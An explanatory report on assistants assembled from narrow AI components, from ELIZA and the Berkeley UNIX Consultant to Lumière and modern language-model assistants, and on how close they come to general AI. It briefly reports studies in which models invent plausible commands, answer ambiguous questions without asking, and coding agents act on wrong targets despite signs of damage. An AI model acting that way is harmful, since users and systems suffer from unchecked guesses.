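# Assistants assembled from narrow AI components, and how close they come to general AI

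## Help systems, their parts and what "general" means

A help system is software that answers questions about other software or helps people use it. Since the 1980s, researchers have built such systems from components that each do one job. One component reads the user's sentence, another estimates what the user already knows, and another works out what the user is trying to do. An assembled system gets its abilities from several components that a designer has joined. People list the same jobs when they describe what a machine with general intelligence would need, which raises the question of how close a well-assembled help system already comes to general AI.

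In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley explained their help system using the request "Do you know how to print a file on the Imagen?", which referred to a laser printer at their site. A good human adviser would understand the words, including the fact that "the Imagen" names a printer, and then guess the aim, mostly without noticing. The literal question calls for a yes or a no, but the person almost certainly wants instructions. The adviser also judges what the asker knows, because a newcomer may need a worked example and an experienced user only the name of a command. *UNIX Consultant*, Wilensky's progress report on the Berkeley system, gives the answer as the print command "lpr" with the argument "-Pip".

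Afterwards the adviser remembers the exchange and does not explain the same thing twice. Advisers also offer help without being asked. *Providing Help and Advice in Task Oriented Systems* (Finin, 1983) describes an onlooker who sees a beginner delete three old versions of a file one by one and mentions that a single PURGE command would have deleted them all. Finin complained that the help systems of the day could not do this because they had no understanding of the user or the topic. Finin's experimental program, WIZARD, recorded only which commands each user had used and which advice they had already received.

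### Four systems

Interactive computers of the early 1970s often had a HELP command, but users had to type the name of the command they wanted to read about, and people who need help tend not to know that name. Shapiro and Kwasny (1975), in *Interactive Consulting via Natural Language*, proposed letting people describe in ordinary English what they wanted to do. To show how little this required, they wrote a new script for ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program, about the file commands of a computer at Indiana University. ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords, ranks them by a preference number, checks the sentence against a pattern for the top keyword and prints a reply from the script. It does no real grammatical analysis.

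Shapiro and Kwasny took their keywords from command names, synonyms and typical uses, and their replies from the manual. The program ranked names of detailed settings above command names, so a question about the ATTACH command's password setting got a reply about that setting rather than about ATTACH in general. When a keyword came up again, the program gave a more specific reply, and when it had no replies left, it asked the user to be more specific. In the session they printed, a user asks how to turn the machine off and gets instructions for logging off. They wrote that building such a consultant was "not much more difficult than writing a manual" with a good index.

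The Berkeley UNIX Consultant, or UC, was far more ambitious. UNIX is an operating system, software for managing files, printers and programs, which users in the 1980s controlled by typing terse commands. In *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (1988), Wilensky, Chin and colleagues called UC "an intelligent 'help' facility". It was meant to teach people UNIX, not to operate it for them. UC could not run commands, so when a user wanted to know who was on the system, it printed an apology and the name of the command that would show this.

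UC has nine main components. A language analyser turns the sentence into a formal representation, and an inference component makes that representation more specific. A goal analyser proposes what the user is trying to achieve, and a user model (a representation of what a particular person knows, wants or prefers) estimates the person's knowledge of UNIX. A central component sets goals for UC itself, and a planner works out the UNIX steps. Two more components select the content of the answer and put it into English. The last lets a user add vocabulary and facts by typing ordinary sentences. UC was never more than a research prototype. Wilensky and colleagues wanted to model how a human consultant works, and they did not think the project needed a usable product to succeed.

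Microsoft's Lumière project began in 1993 and was first demonstrated, on the Excel spreadsheet, in January 1994, according to *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a 1998 conference paper that went online in 2013. A derivative reached the public in January 1997 as the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97. While UC waits for a question, Lumière also monitors what users do with menus, mouse and keyboard, and from this calculates the probability that they need a given kind of help.

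The present-day assistant in these comparisons is a type of system rather than a single program. It has a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. With the Imagen question, the model does the work of UC's analyser, goal analyser and text generator, so nobody has to write those as separate programs. But the model is unlikely to contain the name of a printer in one particular building, so the scaffold has to supply it, typically by fetching a document and adding it to the model's input.

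### Why help was the task

Wilensky and colleagues thought that ambitious AI projects had produced exciting speculation but little useful technology, while projects that produced working systems were too limited in scope to reveal much about the field's central problems. They saw help with an operating system as a way to avoid both problems, because it would limit the breadth of the AI they needed but not the depth. A UNIX consultant needs no knowledge of weather or cooking, but within its subject it must understand language, infer intentions, reason about a problem, find the relevant facts and compose a reply. They proposed the operating system as a replacement for the "blocks world", the tabletop of toy blocks used by earlier language programs.

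Their other reason was that the task is "fail-soft", meaning that a help system can be useful even if it sometimes fails. If software that replaces the command line misreads a request, the user has little recourse, but a help system that cannot answer leaves the user no worse off and can always point to the right page of the manual.

A failure is soft only if the user can see it. In the project's sample session, UC answers the question "What is a file?" with a definition that begins "A directory is a container". An expert would spot the mistake and ignore it, but a beginner, the kind of user UC was meant for, might not notice that such a fluent answer is wrong.

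A help system's builders picked its subject because it was narrow, so the system's success provides evidence about depth but very little about generality.

### Narrow and general

Narrow AI performs well only within the tasks or subject it was built for. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel used the term for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability.

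The terms "narrow" and "general" fit language models badly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines a narrow system as one that performs a single narrow function at human level or better. It reports that most experts class ChatGPT as narrow, along with Siri and Alexa, though some disagree. But ChatGPT has more than one function, so it does not fit that definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative from the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who grade systems on five levels of generality instead of classing them as either narrow or general. A system at the top level can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks.

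Degrees still need a scale, and there are at least three candidates. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled a large collection of definitions down to one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, which takes the actions, and μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or any other situation that responds to actions and gives rewards. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about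 a millionth. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent's intelligence is therefore how well it performs across all these environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, picks the best of them nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. UC would presumably score as badly as Deep Blue. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a test for it. The formula also doesn't measure similarity to humans. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially high, since their brains are specialised for human senses.

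Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all, because developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by writing their own knowledge into the program or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and that learning is evidence of a general ability. A chess program, or a help system whose builders copied its answers out of a manual, may show only that the people who made it were intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is nothing more than that. This seems right, since a consultant who learned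 UNIX slowly and now knows it thoroughly still gives intelligent advice.

The remaining approach measures generality against the range of human abilities. *Learning to Play* (2026) defines AGI as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but cautions that humans are specialists too and that few are equally good at everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that a definition based only on humanity cannot be called general. The argument is logically sound, and Chollet concedes that human generality is general only in a limited sense. The objection matters less for judging assistants, because people bring them human tasks.

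These scales can give different results for the same machine. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on skill acquisition or on a psychologist's profile of human abilities. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 that newer systems have since made outdated, so the individual verdicts matter less than the fact that they differ.

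### Three senses of "close"

Calling an assembled assistant "close" to general AI can mean that it has the same parts. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adapted a checklist of requirements for a general architecture, including large bodies of diverse knowledge, knowledge about one's own knowledge, and learning that continues during use. UC has a surprising number of these in some form. It even stores facts about what it knows, which is how it can tell a user that a command option does not exist. However, the presence of a part does not show how much that part can do.

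A system can also be close to general AI in the sense that it performs similarly, regardless of how it is built. By this measure UC is very far from general AI, and an assistant built on a language model is much closer, although its builders wrote far fewer separate parts. In the monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) is otherwise sceptical of such models but grants that they can write poetry, summarise law and debug code, often as well as a competent human generalist.

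"General" can also mean that the system is on a path to general AI, so that more work of the same kind would get there. This is the hardest claim to establish, because neither a full parts list nor a high score would prove it. Adams and colleagues repeat a warning from the researchers Laird and Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not extend to the others while still meeting the original ones. Kriuk doubts that larger language models are on the path, and calls them "a very long pier" where the field needs a bridge. One of Kriuk's reasons is that a language model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem, for instance by becoming a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests) where that would work better. That demand looks too strong, because a model that can write and run a decision-tree program has little need to become a decision tree.

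### Domain transfer

This report distinguishes general components from narrow ones that work well by testing domain transfer, which means moving the system to a new subject and seeing what people must rebuild before it works there. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless without significant human intervention. Adams and colleagues make a similar point about Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move its technology to insurance or call-centre support, people would have to reprogram much of it and score relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. The first item on their checklist is therefore that new tasks require no reprogramming, though the system may change itself, even drastically.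 Stuart Shapiro, who fitted ELIZA with a help script in 1975, is one of Adams's co-authors.

That script shows why the test has to count more than program code. A person can make ELIZA a consultant on another subject without changing the program, but has to write a new script with every keyword, pattern and reply, so none of the competence transfers. Under Chollet's notion of "developer-aware generalization", a system generalises only when it handles situations that neither it nor its developers have met before, so whatever the developers put in for the new subject counts as their work.

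Moving a help system to a new subject takes less human work with a language model, but that work is harder to measure. Kriuk points out that people still adapt the model by wording its instructions, training it further on chosen examples, and deciding which documents it should retrieve: "The human has been moved, not removed." Unlike UC, a language model may already have been trained on a great deal of text about the supposedly new subject, in which case an easy move is evidence of that training more than of an ability to adapt. A fair test needs a subject that is new to both the model and the people who deploy it, such as the printers in a building that opened last week.

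## Understanding what the user says

UC's language analyser, ALANA, turns a typed sentence into a diagram of concepts and relations that the other components can work on. It uses pattern-concept pairs, each of which links a form of words to a meaning. Wilensky and colleagues gave it 476 patterns and a vocabulary of 284 words.

For "Do you know how to print a file on the Imagen?", ALANA builds an asking event in which the user wants confirmation that UC knows an action that causes a file to be printed on an Imagen printer. ALANA marks the knowing and the printing as hypothetical, since nobody has printed anything yet. The goal analyser then interprets the yes-or-no question as a request for instructions.

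Wilensky and colleagues called this output the sentence's "primal content", meaning what grammar and vocabulary supply without further knowledge. It is deliberately minimal. In "The cat is on the mat", the word "on" expresses the same vague relation of support as in "The notice is on the bulletin board". A reader needs to know about cats and mats, as well as English, to understand that the cat is resting on top of the mat.

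### From a bare meaning to an answer

UC fills in the missing detail by concretion, which means inferring something more specific than the words strictly justify. People take "use a pencil" to mean writing with it and "use a dictionary" to mean looking up a word. The inference can be wrong, because someone might be using the pencil to prop a door open.

When a user asks how to delete a file, ALANA represents a deletion whose object happens to be a file. But UC's builders attached the "rm" command to the more specific concept of file deletion, not to deletion in general, so UC couldn't find the command without concretion.

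For the Imagen question, the mechanism starts at a general concept of printing that also covers newspapers and books. It checks the more specific concepts and moves down to one whose conditions the sentence meets. "Printing a file" adds only the condition that the thing printed is a file, so the mechanism moves there, then to laser printing, and finally to printing on an Imagen. Wilensky and colleagues considered leaving newspapers and books out of UC, but pointed out that it would still need concretion, since printing on the line printer and printing on the laser printer require different answers.

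Once the planner has found the command, UCGen puts the answer into English. Its patterns mix fixed words with slots. The full pattern for a plan is "To" followed by the goal, a comma and the plan. The user has already stated the goal, so UC uses a shorter pattern with only the plan, which gives "Use lpr -Pip." For a novice, it adds an example about printing a file named "foo", based on the full pattern. UCGen works from the diagram rather than the user's wording, so a question about file "protection" gets an answer about file "permission". The builders fitted it to the kinds of answer UC usually gives and expected its simple patterns to fail on more complicated ones.

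### What hand-written patterns covered

English grammar allows "on the Imagen" to describe the printing, the file or even "you". UC never had to choose between these readings, because one of ALANA's patterns for "print" consisted of that verb with "on" and a device, so someone at Berkeley had in effect resolved the ambiguity for printers in advance. The builders added patterns as they needed them, so UC's patterns covered the questions they had thought of. When UC could not handle a request, it generally apologised and asked the user to rephrase. Adding vocabulary was also awkward, because the analyser and the generator stored their linguistic knowledge in two different formats, and UC stored its facts in a third.

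*The OSCON Operating System Consultant* (Mc Kevitt, 2000) describes a rival system that answered questions about more than 40 UNIX and MS-DOS commands. Its files listed the verbs that can mean deleting, such as "erase" and "get rid of", and three names for a printer, including "imagen". Before strangers typed questions into it, the designers had decided that people ask three basic types of question: what a command does or needs, what something is, and how to do something.

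Mc Kevitt and a colleague then had 14 UNIX beginners type questions to what the beginners believed was a computer, while a hidden person wrote the replies. The first analysis found seven types of question, and later analysis found nine. Some users wanted a belief confirmed ("can i remove a directory with files in it?"). Others had no stated goal ("I don't understand what i'm supposed to do"). Mc Kevitt concluded that the types the designers hadn't planned for would cause a major breakdown in the dialogue. Fourteen people are too few to show how common each type is, but they do show that the designers' list was incomplete.

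Shapiro and Kwasny had avoided much of this trouble by requiring less of their system. By their definition, a system understands natural language if people who know what it can do, but have no training in how to phrase requests, can get their requests handled, perhaps after some clarification. A help consultant that meets this definition needs only the gist of a request. (Lumière also did without full parsing and treated the words of a typed query as evidence about what the user needed.) Some keywords were still ambiguous, so Shapiro and Kwasny scripted questions to clarify them. When a user asked about "turnaround time" at the computing centre, the program asked them to choose between dropping or submitting a job and seeing the state of the queues. It could ask a sensible question only where they had foreseen the confusion.

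### Is language understanding "AI-complete"?

Many researchers doubted that anyone could build a full language component separately from the rest of AI. They called the problem "AI-complete", a term usually credited to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes a human-level intelligence. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", which in computer science describes a family of hard problems where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all.

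Stuart Shapiro, who had proposed the keyword consultant, made a clear argument for the claim in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article revised from a 1991 version. Shapiro's premises were that people have put virtually all human knowledge into language, or could, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. Shapiro concluded that "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system."

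Even if that is right, a help system that truly understood its users would not have to be general AI. Shapiro used "complete" to mean the competence of a native speaker, who can talk about anything, whereas the users of a help system mostly talk about software. Wilensky and colleagues also thought that the consultant's task did not generally require "arbitrary knowledge of the world". Shapiro's two positions are therefore compatible.

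Understanding users can still require knowledge from outside the subject. Wilensky and colleagues gave examples such as "My editor just died; how can I save the buffers?" Users talk about programs as living things that can die, and as places that people enter and leave. Someone might also ask why a boarding pass prints too small for the scanner at the gate, which requires a little knowledge of airports. There is no sharp limit to what users might bring up, but because the task is fail-soft, a help system doesn't have to handle all of it.

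The argument has a weakness even for a complete language system. When computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete, they show how to convert other problems into it. Shapiro offered no such conversion between language and the other abilities that make up intelligence. The premises are also about knowledge, not the ability to learn a new skill or control a robot. Shapiro also observed that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, which makes it hard to say when a program would count as complete.

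The premise about encyclopedic knowledge has held up much better than the conclusion. The Jargon File's 2003 wording attributed the failure of all attempts so far to the amount of context and "intelligence" that language seemed to need. Systems became broadly competent when developers stopped entering knowledge by hand and trained models on a large share of what people have written.

### The Imagen question in a language model

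In training, software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. Grammar and facts about printers both help with this prediction, so the model learns both. Developers usually train it further on requests paired with good replies, which teaches it that "Do you know how to...?" normally calls for instructions.

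When the Imagen question comes in, the model represents each fragment as a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list using the lists for the other fragments, so that "print" and "Imagen" affect each other. This does roughly what ALANA's "on" pattern and concretion do, without a rule about printers or a separate stage for the bare meaning. The drawback is that a language model has no single line to correct when it misreads a sentence, whereas a programmer can find and correct the faulty pattern in ALANA.

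To find the printer's local name, the scaffold searches the product documentation for passages that resemble the question, a step called retrieval. Suppose one passage lists the Imagen laser printer as "ip". The model learned the general form of the command, "lpr -P" followed by a printer name, in training, and can combine the two into "lpr -Pip".

If the search finds nothing, the model can still produce a likely continuation of "lpr -P", perhaps "imagen", and the result looks just like a real command. The model can invent options and menu items in the same way. UC guarded against this by storing facts about its own knowledge. It could reply that "ls" has no "-v" option because it had no record of one and had a stored fact that its list of options for simple commands was complete. This works only if the list is accurate. The widely used GNU version of "ls" now has a "-v" option, so UC's answer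 would be wrong there. A modern scaffold can do something similar by checking each proposed command against the installed software before the user sees it.

Retrieval helps models answer questions, but it helps less when the question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. With the passages, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on the clear questions and from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. The models were old by late 2026 (the newest was GPT-4.1), so these scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The gap between the two kinds of question is more likely to last, because a document can supply a missing fact but often can't show which of two things the user meant.

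### Vague requests and clarifying questions

The models in this experiment almost never asked what an ambiguous question meant, as a person can. The Claude models asked most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. Su and Cardie describe this as knowing but not showing, and suggest that training rewards confident answers more than expressions of doubt.

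Saying that the models "know" when a question is ambiguous is probably too generous. Many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their success came from overusing the label. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. The experiment also told the models to answer, which doesn't encourage them to ask clarifying questions. Retrieved passages made such questions even rarer, which is more worrying for help systems because the documents that stop an assistant from inventing a printer's name may also make it less likely to ask which printer the user means.

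Newer models ask more questions when they have an easy way to do so, but how often they ask varies widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of them on office tasks in a simulated company, with important details missing and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, GPT-5.2 asked its first one 43% of the way through the work on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through. By then, a wrong assumption could already have affected much of the work.

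A wrong guess does more harm when the assistant can act. UC could only give advice, so a user had a chance to notice a mistake before typing the command. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of coding agents on 69 families of system-administration tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the aim and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake would be damaging had only a weak effect on their behaviour.

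Simply instructing a model to ask questions does not solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained models with a reward for useful questions. A separate, unchanging model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is the difference between the logarithms:

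$$\text{gain} = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{with reply}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{without reply})$$

If "Which printer do you mean?" gets a reply that raises the probability of the right command from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. If "Can you tell me more?" gets a reply that leaves the probability at 0.2, the gain is zero. Rewarding this gain teaches a model how to ask but not when, so Li and colleagues added a bonus or penalty that depends on whether people had labelled the original request as ambiguous.

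An assistant must also use the reply and know when to stop asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) criticises earlier tests for judging single questions instead of this whole process. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. It scores the agents' clarification separately from whether the finished program passes all its tests. This is useful because an agent can ask an excellent question and still build the wrong program.

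### Moving the language component to a new subject

If a hospital wanted to adapt UC into a help system for its pharmacy label printer, people would have to write new vocabulary and patterns for ALANA, a new hierarchy of concepts for concretion, new output patterns for UCGen, and the facts about the printer. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a survey of AI for political scientists, Mallery (1988) wrote that a moderately complex system of hand-coded knowledge normally took about two years to build. Even a narrow subject needed a couple of hundred rules, and experts often could not put everything they knew into words.

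Mc Kevitt argued that OSCON's modular design would make such a move easier, and the program covered two operating systems. But people talk about deleting and printing files in much the same way on UNIX and MS-DOS. For the pharmacy, programmers could see from the separate modules which word lists and grammar rules to replace, but they would still have to write the replacements.

With a language model, the hospital mainly has to supply the machine's manual and a list of local names, and then check the answers. Nobody has to write down the ways a pharmacist might ask for a label. Even if the training text never mentions the machine, the model can read its manual and relate it to a question in ordinary English. Reading and writing English has therefore become a general component by the test of domain transfer, which it was not in UC.

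Deciding when to ask for clarification is harder to transfer. A wrong guess about an office printer wastes paper, but a wrong guess about a drug label could harm a patient, so the pharmacy assistant should ask in cases where the office assistant can reasonably guess. Someone who knows the pharmacy has to decide which cases those are. With a training method like that of Li and colleagues, they may also have to label a new set of requests as clear or ambiguous.

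## Building a model of the user

UC has to estimate what the user already knows, usually from only a few questions, to decide whether "Use lpr -Pip." needs an example. A record of past commands alone, like the one in Finin's WIZARD, gives no basis for estimating what else the user knows. KNOME, the user model David Chin built for UC, can estimate whether the user knows facts that have never come up.

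### Four kinds of user, four grades of fact

KNOME sorts users into novices, beginners, intermediates and experts, and it grades facts about UNIX as simple, mundane, complex or esoteric. The command "rm", which deletes a file, is simple, and the spelling checker is mundane. The fact that deleting a file requires permission to change the directory that holds it is complex. Esoteric facts serve special needs, and even an expert may not know them.

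A small table connects the two scales. Wilensky and colleagues assumed that experts know all the simple and mundane facts and most of the complex ones, that intermediates know all the simple facts, and that novices know a few simple facts and nothing harder. UC can use the table to estimate a user's level from what they say, and then to predict what else they know. Someone who asks how to delete a file evidently doesn't know "rm" and is probably a novice or a beginner, so UC can infer that they don't know about directory permissions either. Someone who uses the word "inode", the record that UNIX keeps about each file, is probably well past that stage. KNOME can also store facts about an individual user, which override the table.

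UC then leaves out of its answer whatever the user probably knows already. It can also use that knowledge to shorten an explanation. If the user knows "uptime", which reports on a single machine, UC can explain "ruptime" by comparing the two commands instead of listing everything "ruptime" reports about the machines on a network.

The scheme depends on people learning UNIX in roughly the same order. A typesetter may know a lot about printing and almost nothing about directories, so any single label will be wrong about part of what this person knows. The error does little harm, since it only makes the answer a little too long or too short. There is little evidence of how often KNOME's estimates were right.

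### What hidden experts could infer

KNOME's evidence comes from what people type to UC. Horvitz and colleagues wanted Lumière to infer people's needs from their behaviour, and they began by checking whether human experts could. They gave people with different levels of skill a set of tasks in Excel, and told them that an experimental help system would watch and occasionally offer advice on a second monitor. The "help system" was an Excel expert in another room, who could see the person's screen, mouse movements and typing but did not know what the tasks were.

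The experts worked out people's goals, but they found it hard. They were usually unsure what the person wanted and whether a given piece of advice was worth offering. Sometimes they recognised a goal suddenly after a period of confusion.

People took bad advice seriously even though they believed it came from an experimental program, and they began trying out the features it mentioned. This looked to the expert like proof that the guess had been right, so the expert gave more advice of the same kind and led the person further off course. With practice the experts offered less advice, broke it into small steps and made it conditional on what the person might be trying to do. Horvitz and colleagues gave no counts, so the study shows that bad advice can mislead people in this way but not how often it does. Any system that learns from users' reactions could make the same mistake, because people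 may follow up a suggestion that they didn't need.

The experts also helped identify clues that software could detect. People who need help may scroll back and forth, open one menu after another, or stop suddenly after a burst of activity. They may also undo what they have just done, close a dialog box without using it, or use a long series of commands where a shortcut would do.

### From mouse clicks to probabilities

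Software of the time did not report its users' actions in a form that Lumière could use, so the team worked with Excel's developers on a special version that reported when a user visited a menu, opened or closed a dialog box, or selected a chart or a column. One such event means very little, so the team wrote a small language for combining events into observations. It could count how often something happened within a period, check whether events came in a certain order, or detect that nothing had happened for a given number of seconds. The designers used it to define patterns such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The language could also adjust its time limits to the speed at which a person worked, since a ten-second pause is more unusual for a fast worker.

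The observations then went into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what, with probabilities attached. One of the team's small networks contains a variable for whether the user would welcome help. If the user would, pauses and menu searches become more likely. Low expertise or a difficult task makes a need for help more likely. The program observes the effects and calculates backwards to the probable causes. Distraction can also cause a pause, so evidence that the user is distracted makes the pause a weaker sign of trouble. Experts helped to build the networks and supplied the probabilities. The model in the Excel prototype covered about 40 problems that a user might have.

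An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that at any given moment there is a 0.1 chance that a user would welcome help. A pause is 3 times as likely if help is welcome as if it is not, and a menu search is 5 times as likely. Lumière observes both. The odds that help is welcome start at 0.1 to 0.9, and each clue multiplies them:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 3 \times 5 = \frac{15}{9}$$

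Odds of 15 to 9 are a probability of 15/24, or 0.625. It takes both clues to make it more likely than not that the user would welcome help.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether the user would welcome help. Among people who would welcome it, those who pause must be no more likely than the rest to search the menus, and the same must be true among people who would not. This is doubtful, because people often pause to read the menus they search. If every menu search involved a pause, the pause would add no information, and the correct probability would be 5/14, or about 0.36. Designers can correct for this by adding an arrow between the two clues, but experts then have to estimate more probabilities.

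Old evidence must also count for less, because a user who was lost in the menus five minutes ago may have found the right command since. For some observations, the experts specified how long the evidence kept its full strength and how quickly it faded afterwards, for example by giving it a half-life measured in user actions. Suppose the ratio for the menu search in the example has faded from 5 to 3, and the user has just paused again, so the pause still counts in full. The odds are now 9 to 9, and the probability falls to 0.5. Fading the evidence is a shortcut that avoids using a much larger network to represent how the user's goal changes over time.

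When a user typed a question, the Lumière prototype picked out any of the roughly 600 terms it recognised and estimated how relevant each was to each problem. It then combined the probabilities from the words with those from the user's actions by a weighted multiplication. For example, someone who has just made a chart might ask how to "change the numbers on the side". The words alone could refer to row numbers or to the chart's axis, but the user's recent actions make the axis more likely.

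Lumière also kept a lasting profile of each user's competence, including the tasks they had completed and the help topics they had read. The profile served much the same purpose as KNOME's categories, but Lumière combined it with many other pieces of evidence. At the end of a session, the prototype could recommend reading on problems it had repeatedly rated as likely.

### What the Office Assistant left out

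The Office Assistant of 1997 covered far more user goals than the Lumière prototype, up to thousands for each Office program. But Horvitz and colleagues called its models shallower, and it lacked much of what made Lumière distinctive. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not reason about the user's competence. It considered only the most recent actions, and few combinations of them, and it analysed typed questions without using those actions. It showed the results of its inference only when a user asked, whereas Lumière could offer help when the inferred need was high enough.

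Many people remember the Assistant as Clippy, an animated paperclip that interrupted them with unwanted advice. In the version Microsoft sold, a relatively simple set of rules triggered these interruptions, not the Bayesian inference. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, an undated web page, that the Office team added the rules to bring the character forward with tips. The researchers had worried that this would distract people. This history differs from the popular account, in which people disliked Clippy because an artificial intelligence kept guessing wrongly what they were doing.

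This account comes from someone with an interest in defending the research, although the 1998 conference paper also reports that the product did not use Lumière's method for offering help. Even if the account is entirely right, it doesn't show that people would have liked the full version. The hidden experts, who were probably better at guessing than any program of the 1990s, had distracted people too. A lasting profile could at least have helped spare experienced users some of the advice meant for beginners.

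### User models for everything on the screen

Lumière's designers had to list in advance everything a user might need. Horvitz later worked on a system without such a list, described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025). It takes screenshots as a person works in any application, and a model describes the screenshots in words. A language model then writes statements about the person, each with a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. While the lead author was writing the paper, the system recorded that he periodically looked at ice cream recipes. After he sent some to a colleague during a meeting, it changed this to "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised its confidence from 6 to 10 out of 10.

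The first test of the system used email. Eighteen people each let it read their last 200 messages and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence score. A version that couldn't look up or revise earlier statements did almost as well, with 74%, so most of the accuracy came from the language model's reading of single messages.

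Shaikh and colleagues also say the confidence scores are well calibrated, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on email, but it would have scored 0.18 by giving every statement the same confidence of 0.76. In a second test, on screenshots, people rated 79% of the statements as accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a system would get by always answering 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer in an assistant than too much. Even so, the scores are not informative enough for Lumière's method, which uses probabilities to decide what to do.

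In the screenshot test, five people used an assistant based on the user model for five days. On the first day, it only watched. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one person, it used what appeared on the screen to draw up a schedule for moving house that took into account the budget, the moving date and the roommate. Another 21% of suggestions were promising, but the assistant failed to carry them out. It also offered help with things people were already finishing. Two of the five wanted to keep the system. However, they were acquaintances of the researchers or of those acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed it for someone they didn't trust.

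A broad user model can also go wrong in ways that KNOME could not. One person's model included interests taken from a phishing email. Participants in the email test flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy, even though the system had a component designed to filter out such material.

These systems greatly reduce the work of moving to a new subject. To adapt KNOME to the pharmacy label printer, someone would have to grade every fact about the printer by difficulty. Lumière could still use a pause or an undo command as a clue, but the hospital would need a specially adapted version of the label program, a new list of problems and new probabilities. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) describes an assistant that uses only screen recordings to suggest better ways of working, so it needs no special version of the program it watches. But the hospital would have to let the assistant see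 its patients' data.

### How well do these models predict people?

Predicting what people will do next is a harder test of a user model than asking them whether its statements about them are accurate, because they may say yes to statements too vague to be useful. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) uses a month of phone activity from 20 people, with more than 360,000 actions. The paper's model reasons about what the person is doing, looks up its own notes on similar occasions, and predicts the next several actions. In training, another language model scores from 0 to 1 how closely the prediction matches what the person did, and the reward depends on that score.

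On new data from the same people, 17.1% of the predictions scored at least 0.5, as did 26% of those the model was most confident about. This was 39% better on average than the strongest method without such training. These are respectable results, since a person can do thousands of things with a phone, but an assistant that acted on every prediction would usually be wrong. A help system only has to recognise a problem, such as someone trying to reply to a message and being unable to find the attachment, rather than predict every tap.

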